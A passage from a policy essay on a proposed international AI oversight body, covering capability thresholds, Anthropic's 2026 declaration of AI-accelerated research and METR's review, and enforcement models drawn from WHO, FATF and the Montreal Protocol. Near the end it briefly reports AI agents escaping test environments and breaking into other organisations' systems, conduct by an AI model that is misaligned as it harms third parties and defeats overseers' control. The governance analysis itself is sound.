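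The EU's figure would also be far too low for calling ministers together. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached almost four times that figure in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. If each had triggered a meeting, states would have met more than once a month on average since the first came out in 2023. The threshold is better suited to its actual purpose of deciding which developers have extra duties.

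In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure closer to ability: pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models. Kaplan thinks loss is excellent for research but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, does not affect it. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss while its models became much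 better at the tasks that worry governments.

### Thresholds on what a model can do

The leading companies have written thresholds that describe dangerous abilities directly. Most concern helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or automating AI research. Automating research is included because models that do much of the work of improving their successors could make AI progress too fast for people to oversee.

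| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (earlier version) | High: meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Critical: help for experts to create new, highly dangerous ones | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
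| Cyberattack | Under study, with no formal threshold (2025 version) | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| AI research | Replaces all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress (July 2026 version) | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI |

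The companies worry about similar things but measure them differently. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a twofold acceleration, while OpenAI's critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration from a different baseline. If progress at both companies tripled in speed, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would still be below its critical one. An institution that relied on company thresholds would have to treat the same event differently depending on which company it happened at. Phrases such as "meaningful help" and "severe harm" also leave a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies them.

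Companies can rewrite their thresholds too. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerating progress. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into two levels. The July 2026 version compares a model with the whole research staff instead of an entry-level researcher. Such changes can be reasonable as people learn which abilities matter. But states could not rely on a threshold that a developer can raise as its models approach it, so the institution would need to write its own thresholds.

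### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the company's policy, as described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. This doubling is measured against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

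| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | METR later considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by this date |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR examines internal data and interviews staff |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
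| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment announces that Anthropic has met it |

Zinner points out that the last two entries can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current ones.

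METR had come close to the same conclusion by measurement. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' are.

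METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR's team was not unanimous about the overall result. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the information the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered.

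#### Who would have told the institution

Anthropic defined the threshold, declared that it had been crossed and chose how to announce this. It announced the crossing in a prospectus for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. If the proposed institution had existed and Anthropic had no duty to notify it, the institution might have learned of the crossing from the financial press.

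METR could have raised the alarm earlier through its contacts in government, since it works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. But it had accepted Anthropic's right to redact non-public information, so it could hardly have sent that information to a foreign body. The US government could have notified the institution if a treaty had required it to, but the United States has not even signed the Call.

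The date would also have been open to argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had seen only the public version of the assessment. An institution that waited for the developer's own statement would have acted four days after Cotra's conclusion and almost four months after 15 July.

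#### What states would have seen and could have decided

In August, governments would have read in the public version of the report that the acceleration was below a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. A state would have needed that version to know how close the company was to a factor of two.

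By mid-November, states would have had METR's conclusions, its analysis of the index and a short passage in a prospectus. The determination rests on expectations, but states would not have had Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which were among the redacted evidence. Zinner notes that the company doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

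The sensible first decision would have been to ask for the missing evidence. States could have asked Anthropic to show its forecasts in confidence to a few experts from different countries. They could also have asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the same measurements, since a meeting about Anthropic alone would reveal little about its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena the full report. An institution without powers of its own would need a national authority like Congress to do that.

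A meeting of states in mid-November could also have recommended how long every developer should wait before using a new model to improve the next one. On 30 November, Anthropic set its own rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this wholly inadequate. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

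### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, already follows most of this chain. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious health event. If the event might be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within another 24 hours. An event meets this test if at least two of four things are true: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO can also pursue reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

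The Director-General then consults an Emergency Committee of experts, which only advises, and decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members were against it and six in favour. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless WHO renews them. They are not binding, but a state that goes beyond them and significantly disrupts international traffic has to give WHO its reasons.

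Several of these rules would suit AI. A government must notify WHO when an emergency is possible, so it does not have to wait for scientific certainty. One named person makes the decision, which prevents a divided committee from blocking it. WHO can also act on information from outside the government, and an AI institution would need to be able to act on information from evaluators and whistleblowers.

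The main difference is that WHO convenes experts first, while the Call has states meet and doesn't mention experts. Ministers would be poorly qualified to judge whether a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means a company has doubled its pace. An expert committee could examine the evidence within days, under confidentiality rules if necessary, and tell governments how sure it was.

WHO's record shows that a good procedure can still be slow. WHO quickly declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, about two weeks after the first reports from Mexico. But when Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The independent panel that reviewed its response in 2015 called the delays unjustifiable and suggested an intermediate level of alert. In the next large Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo,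 WHO declared an emergency in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began and only after its emergency committee had met four times.

WHO's emergency committee was divided over Covid-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, and WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have done so at least a week earlier. The panel was more critical of governments, many of which did little in February despite the declaration. Others closed their borders against WHO's advice.

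A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists. A government with a frontier developer would have similar reasons to wait, since a declaration could hurt a valuable company and show rivals how far ahead it is. Anthropic crossed its threshold during a stock market listing, so securities law gave it a reason to disclose the risk to investors. A private company without plans to list would have had less reason to tell anyone.

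### Noticing a threshold too late

A meeting called after a capability threshold is crossed may come too late to influence the development that crossed it. Anthropic concedes in its filing that much of its evidence on acceleration comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Outsiders see the progress even later, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by ordinary progress.

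Delay matters more as progress speeds up. If Anthropic did double its pace by mid-July, the four months until its announcement brought as much progress as eight months at the earlier pace.

Cotra argues that the pace may not stay at double. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, and Cotra's model is deliberately simple. But if AI help keeps growing at that rate, states might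 have only months between a first warning and a much larger change.

The best reply to this objection is to act on forecasts. Anthropic's policy already allows this, and the EU requires a developer to give notice when it learns that it will pass 10²⁵ operations. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds, so that a test gives warning before a model reaches the dangerous ability. The institution could require notice when a developer expects to cross a threshold within six months, and again when most of its staff get access to the model. Evaluators inside a company could check the dates of these internal releases, since METR had access to them.

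Forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a predicted crossing of a threshold is easier to dismiss than an observed one. A first alert could so go to experts and national institutes, and ministers could meet only if the experts advised it. This would be close to the intermediate alert level that the Ebola panel wanted.

### Disputed measurements

Developers and evaluators already disagree about how fast AI is speeding up research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people judge their own speed-up poorly. METR could make these criticisms because it had examined the company's reasoning, which a foreign government would rarely be able to do.

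Measurement is also getting harder, even for public models, as METR researchers report in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A faster trend also doesn't reveal its cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rather than to AI doing the research. Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its speed.

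A rule about uncertainty would help more than a perfect test. The institution could call states together when a developer, with independent evaluators, cannot show that a model is below the threshold. The developer would then have a reason to share evidence, because withholding it would no longer postpone the meeting. Developers have already acted on this kind of uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its weapons threshold. OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The IAEA can similarly report a state when it cannot verify where nuclear material has gone.

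Such a rule would cause more meetings, some of them unnecessary. Governments might start sending junior officials if they had to meet every few weeks, so the thresholds would have to be high enough that states met perhaps once or twice a year.

### What a meeting without powers can change

The hardest objection to answer is that states could meet, express concern and take no action. February 2020 supports this objection, because many governments still waited to act when they had a formal declaration and published advice.

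Companies say they cannot take some of the measures they consider necessary on their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* pairs capability thresholds with the company's own plans and, separately, with recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Those recommendations could be the agenda for a first meeting of states. If each government whose developers were affected said publicly whether it would apply them, companies would know what their competitors had to do. It would also be harder for a company to use its rivals as an excuse for not acting.

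The two most important governments, the United States and China, have started to build a direct channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes steps by the White House towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline is quick and needs no international institution, but it connects only two countries and deals only with incidents, which would exclude Anthropic's crossing of a capability threshold in November. The institution could give other states the same information and keep a record of what each state promised.

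The institution could also borrow WHO's rule that states explain themselves. After a threshold was crossed, it would issue temporary recommendations, such as a waiting period before a new model helps to train the next one. Each government with a frontier developer would have to report within a few days whether it was following them and why. This is weaker than an order, which would require powers the Call does not request, but a government would have to put a refusal in writing. For Anthropic's crossing, the most important report would have been from the United States, which would have had to provide one only if it had joined the institution.

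## What enforcement powers the body could have

The Call gives the proposed institution no enforcement powers and does not explain why.

The Call gives the body tasks but no penalties, probably because penalties would have made it harder to gather many signatures quickly. A penalty raises questions such as who imposes it, on whom and by what majority, and the governments of Germany, Kazakhstan and Singapore might well have answered them differently. The Call also remains open to other leaders, and threatening American or Chinese companies with sanctions would have made it harder for their governments to join later.

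The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which did demand enforcement, fits this explanation. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff of AI companies, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). They wanted an agreement that would enforce existing frameworks and the companies' voluntary commitments. But they signed as individuals, so none of them had to promise that a government would enforce these.

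Others have since asked for more than the Call does. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, replied a week later in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that oversight has to be independent and binding. Guterres's November appeal included independent, credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), but that is a weaker demand than asking for penalties.

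### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Who carries it out | Treaty text it needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | The institution's staff | A right to publish without the consent of the state or company concerned | The governing board, if it has to approve reports |
| Suspend membership or benefits | The member states, by vote | Grounds for suspension, a list of benefits and a voting rule | Enough members to defeat the vote |
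| Recommend that members restrict market access | Each member, under its own law | A procedure for finding a breach, and a duty to act if states want more than a recommendation | Any member, for its own market |
| Refer a case to the Security Council | The institution refers, the Council decides and states act | A clause on when to refer; the Council's powers come from the UN Charter | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, by veto |
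| Give orders to companies | The institution, with the help of national courts | A clause that gives its orders legal force in every member state | National courts, and any state that stays out or leaves |

The body could publish its findings, which takes little effort and can still harm the states it criticizes. After auditors published their findings on Thailand's aviation regulator, other governments acted on them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, at the least intrusive end of the range. Outsiders can also assess governments already. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for sorting governments into five tiers, and for AI agents a government can reach the top two only if it has taken regulatory action as well as written rules. An official assessment should probably make the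 same distinction, since passing a law is much easier than applying it.

As with the IAEA, suspension works only if membership is worth having. A state could lose its vote, its access to shared test facilities, or its access to other members' incident reports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, suspended Russia in February 2023 over the war in Ukraine. Russia lost its say in FATF's decisions, but FATF has not added it to the blacklist it uses to warn banks about risky countries. A suspended state might also stop admitting evaluators, so an AI treaty should let the institution withdraw a state's benefits without ending its duty to accept checks.

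The Security Council has the broadest legal powers. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it obliged all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of private groups, so it could presumably also oblige them to regulate AI developers. Such a decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, both have a veto, so either could block action against its own companies. Neither could veto a discussion of them, because adding a case to the agenda is a procedural vote. Since 2022, the General Assembly has also held a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto.

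The cases of Iran and North Korea show how much a referral to the UN Security Council depends on agreement among its permanent members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls the process highly politicised and says AI needs faster responses.

International bodies almost never give orders to companies. One exception is the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its council can issue emergency orders suspending a company's mining to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. But the United States has never joined the convention, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for American permits to mine in international waters without the Authority's approval. A frontier AI developer might not need to turn to another government to avoid an order, because it may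 already be based in a country outside the AI treaty.

### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on states

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty. FATF cannot fine a state or a bank, yet governments regularly change their laws to satisfy it.

Experts from other countries compare a state's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then use 11 outcomes to judge whether the laws work in practice. FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the results that lead to closer review, such as poor ratings on 20 or more recommendations or low effectiveness on six or more outcomes. The state normally has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it publicly.

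According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), if a country does not improve enough, a regional group of experts drafts an action plan with its government, which commits at a high political level to completing the plan by a deadline. FATF then adds the country to its "grey list" and follows its progress. When the government has completed the plan, the experts visit to check that the reforms are real and likely to last, and FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

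The "black list" is for the most serious cases. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) calls on members to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and payments, to business with the listed countries, and to take countermeasures against the worst of them. In October 2026 Iran and North Korea faced countermeasures, while Myanmar faced only the extra checks, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A list without legal force can still reach banks through national authorities. According to the same report, the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions about the changes to FATF's lists and said they should take FATF's position into account when they review their procedures.

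FATF has a good record of securing formal compliance. By October 2024 it had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112, of which 85 had made the required reforms and left the process. These figures come from *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's own finding that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

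The process is slow by the standards of AI development. The four countries that left the grey list in October 2026 had been on it for between two years (Côte d'Ivoire) and four (the Democratic Republic of the Congo), according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Vietnam had missed the deadlines for all ten items in its action plan by May 2025. Nearly a year and a half later, FATF expressed serious concern and said it would consider its next step if it saw no progress by February 2027.

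Politics also affects the lists. Japan wants FATF to take Myanmar off the black list to make it easier for companies to do business there, according to AsiaOne's *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026). FATF has about 40 members, and in practice three or four objections are enough to stop a proposal. Some fairly large countries have left lawyers, estate agents and similar professions partly outside the rules for years, and FATF has no obvious way to make them change.

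FATF has at least tried to focus its reviews on more important targets. It announced criteria in October 2024 that give priority to its own members, rich countries and those with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and expects to list half as many countries with little administrative capacity as a result. An AI institution would have even more reason to start with the strongest states, because a poor country without large data centres can do little damage by regulating frontier training badly.

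States could start FATF-style reviews of AI regulation without a treaty, which makes this one of the easiest models to copy. Reviewers would ask whether a government requires tests before deployment, whether its regulator sees the results, and whether it has ever stopped or delayed a model. A list of badly regulated countries would be harder to copy. Banks take FATF seriously because they depend on foreign banks, whose governments may penalise careless dealings. An AI list would matter only if chip exporters, cloud companies and large customers treated developers from listed countries with similar caution. They might do so with a small newcomer, but most could hardly avoid American developers.

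### How the Montreal Protocol restricted trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators had to deal with the risk that a state outside the agreement would attract the industry and sell to everyone else, and AI standards would face the same risk.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol made staying outside the treaty unattractive. Parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-member states from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also stopped importing certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The parties could exempt a non-member from these restrictions if they found that it was following the treaty's rules anyway.

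The protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of 1986 world consumption had ratified it. From the start, therefore, a country that stayed out risked losing most of its customers and suppliers because of the trade restrictions. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years to meet the limits, and from the early 1990s a fund paid for much of their switch to other chemicals. Every UN member state has since joined. It is hard to say how much of that success came from the trade rules, because the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes also helped.

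The parties have been gentler with members that fall behind. In 1995 Russia told them it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, but it also took money from foreign donors to close the factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't tell from a clean circuit board whether the factory used them. A car part designed with AI, or a program written with it, would show as little evidence of how it was made.

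The other difficulty is that nearly all frontier models come from outside the twenty countries behind the Call, so these countries would lose access to them if they refused to trade in AI with states outside their agreement. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it covered two thirds of the world's CFC consumption. A similar condition, requiring two thirds of the world's frontier training, would prevent this problem, but the agreement could then start only once the United States had joined.

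### Certifying governments instead of companies

The proposal by Trager and colleagues, based mainly on the systems used in aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), combines reviews of states with restrictions on trade. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would write minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI. It would certify states, not companies or models, if their laws met the standards and they had the means to enforce those laws. Members would ban by law the import of products that use AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to such states.

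The standards could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, and would have to give its regulator details of the training method, data and hardware in advance. AI firms above a certain size would also need a licence, and would have to show that their systems were secure. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind. They would not be allowed to rent computing power to unlicensed firms, and would have to account for every advanced chip they bought.

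Those numbers date from 2023 and would now cover a great deal. The limit for models is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 1,000 chips is a hundredth of the cluster in the verification section's training example. Trager and colleagues expected regulators would have to adjust the limit for models as algorithms improved.

One proposal is to make enforcement a condition of the certificate. Suppose ten states have certificates and one of them wants to keep buying from an uncertified country. Without the condition, it can keep that trade and lose nothing, so each of the ten has a reason to leave enforcement to the others. With the condition, it loses its certificate and the other nine have to stop buying from it. The state then loses more by ignoring the rule than by enforcing it, provided that selling to the other nine is worth more to it than buying from the uncertified country.

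They would be if the uncertified country were small, but if it were the United States, many governments would probably make the opposite calculation. Trager and colleagues also warn that the departure of a few important markets could set off a cascade in which the condition collapses. They suggest starting with a group of willing states and expanding later. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, that a few major players could be enough to begin.

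Under the plan, developers would show their secrets only to their own government's regulator, which makes leaks to rival states less likely than with international inspectors. A state without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. Trade law would probably not block the plan. World Trade Organization rules have exceptions for safety and for essential security interests, but a restriction may have to pass a "necessity test" based on how important its aim is, how far it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would do. Trager and colleagues think import and export controls based on agreed international standards would be likely to pass if they reduced the risks.

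The ban on products is the weakest part because it is hard to tell which products were made with an uncertified model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on restricting circuit boards for the same reason. The proposal suggests marking digital files and tracing them through the supply chain, as some certifiers do with timber. But AI now writes a large share of the software at many companies, so an exporter might not know which models contributed to its own product. A narrower ban, on selling access to uncertified models, would be much easier to enforce. It would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, so the body would have to rely mainly on export controls on chips to restrict those.

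### What the EU and the United States can already compel

Even without an international institution, the EU can already force a frontier developer to act by controlling access to its market, and the United States can do so through its authority over companies based there.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their availability in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

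Under the AI Act, if the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it can discuss the matter with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel or change any fine the Commission imposes. These rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, but a developer can avoid them by leaving that market.

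These powers may soon face their first serious test. Reuters (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. But some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model that Europeans use but could do little about a more dangerous one that a company is still developing. The incidents that worried the Call's signatories include cases of this kind.

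In June 2026, a US executive order set out a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives this account and describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

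The directive required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, according to European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). A company that serves customers over the internet cannot easily verify each customer's nationality, which may explain why Anthropic withdrew the models altogether. The government did not have to persuade any other state, and no international body reviewed its decision.

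These cases suggest that the institution may not need its own power to stop a model. It could send a well-supported finding to a government that does have that power, and ask for a public answer. In Europe it could send the finding to the Commission, which can test the model itself before acting. In the United States it could only hope that the administration would listen. This arrangement could start under existing law, but it would leave smaller countries with less influence than they might want, since they would still depend on decisions made in Brussels and Washington.

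### Objections to giving the institution these powers

#### Loss of sovereignty

An institution that could order a company to stop training would take a decision about national industry and security away from elected governments. Legislators might reasonably ask why foreign officials, whom their voters cannot remove, should make that decision. Certification avoids much of this problem because each government writes and enforces its own law. A state could still refuse to comply, but it would lose trade.

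Another reply is that many states have less sovereignty over AI than the objection assumes. Uppsala University (2026) points out that countries that adopt foreign frontier models depend on the states that control those models, and may lose access to the models or their best features. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed Europeans that this could happen, and the European AI Forum responded by demanding a summit on AI sovereignty. Such countries might gain influence by joining an institution where they have a vote.

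This argument will not persuade everybody. Uppsala University draws a different conclusion from the same dependence, and suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own frontier models. The argument hardly works for the United States, which would be giving up freedom of action that it really has.

#### Concentration of power

A body that could inspect every frontier developer and stop any of them would be very valuable to whoever controlled it. A powerful member could use inspections to copy a rival's methods, or accuse a foreign company of a breach to help its own companies. Trager and colleagues note that states are thought to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

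The usual remedy is to divide the work so that nobody controls the whole process. Independent evaluators could gather the evidence, an expert panel could decide whether there was a breach, the members could choose the response, and national authorities could carry it out. A company could challenge the national authorities' actions in court. This division would make enforcement slower, and a rule that requires broad agreement could also let a few determined members protect an ally. Japan's efforts on behalf of Myanmar show that even a technical list attracts this kind of lobbying. In an emergency, the institution could issue temporary recommendations, as the WHO does.

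#### Rules written by the largest companies

The leading developers know the most about frontier models, so they will have a large part in writing the standards. They may favour tests they have already passed, or paperwork that only a company with a large legal staff can manage. If the body enforces such standards, they could keep competitors out of the market.

A threshold that exempts small models would protect most small firms, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders. Voting rules can also help. Trager and colleagues cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its general assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so the economic chamber cannot outvote the other two. An AI institution could give companies a similar minority share. The other members would also need money for their own technical staff, because members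 who cannot follow the details of an evaluation will tend to accept the companies' version of it.

#### A liability shield for developers

Brakel welcomed the idea of an international institution and the companies' offers to admit inspectors, but insisted that neither come with a liability shield. Such a shield protects a company from lawsuits, for example if it can show that it met an official standard. Under such a shield, if a certified model caused a disaster that the official tests had not covered, the victims would get nothing, and the developer would have had little reason to look for risks beyond the tests.

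The treaty could prevent this by stating that compliance does not limit anyone's liability. Trager and colleagues want liability alongside licensing, and recommend new penalties because American law makes it difficult to sue over many possible harms. Companies may object that they will not share damaging information if it can be used against them in court. One compromise is to follow international aviation rules, which separate accident investigations from proceedings that assign blame. A similar rule for AI could limit how courts use what a company tells investigators, while leaving victims free to sue and to prove their case with other evidence.

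## How the body could be founded and tied to the United Nations

An international body gets its powers from its founding legal text, which states can write in several ways. Their choice determines which governments have to agree, which ones the rules bind and who pays. The Call doesn't specify which way they should choose. In November the Secretary-General pointed to two existing UN mechanisms that states could use, a scientific panel and a yearly conference. Neither could set standards, check developers or call an urgent meeting of states under its present mandate.

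### A vote in the General Assembly

The quickest route is a General Assembly resolution. Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the Assembly can create subsidiary organs, which belong to the UN and need no treaty. It founded the UN Environment Programme this way in December 1972, six months after the Stockholm conference. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, and most resolutions need a simple majority. Resolutions on the budget and other important questions need two thirds of the yes and no votes, which is 129 if every state votes yes or no. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). To reach 129 votes, those 32 states would need 97 others to vote with them.

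No state can veto a General Assembly resolution. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body that collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria, although Russia and China voted against it. But the Syrian government refused to let the investigators in, and the body depended on voluntary contributions for its first few years.

An AI body with the same legal basis would have the same problem. The Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff and bill members for the UN budget, but otherwise it can only make recommendations to governments. The body could publish advisory standards and invite states to meetings, but it could examine a developer's models only if the developer agreed or a national law required access. Its budget would also be vulnerable, because the United States and China together are billed for about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget.

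### A new treaty organisation

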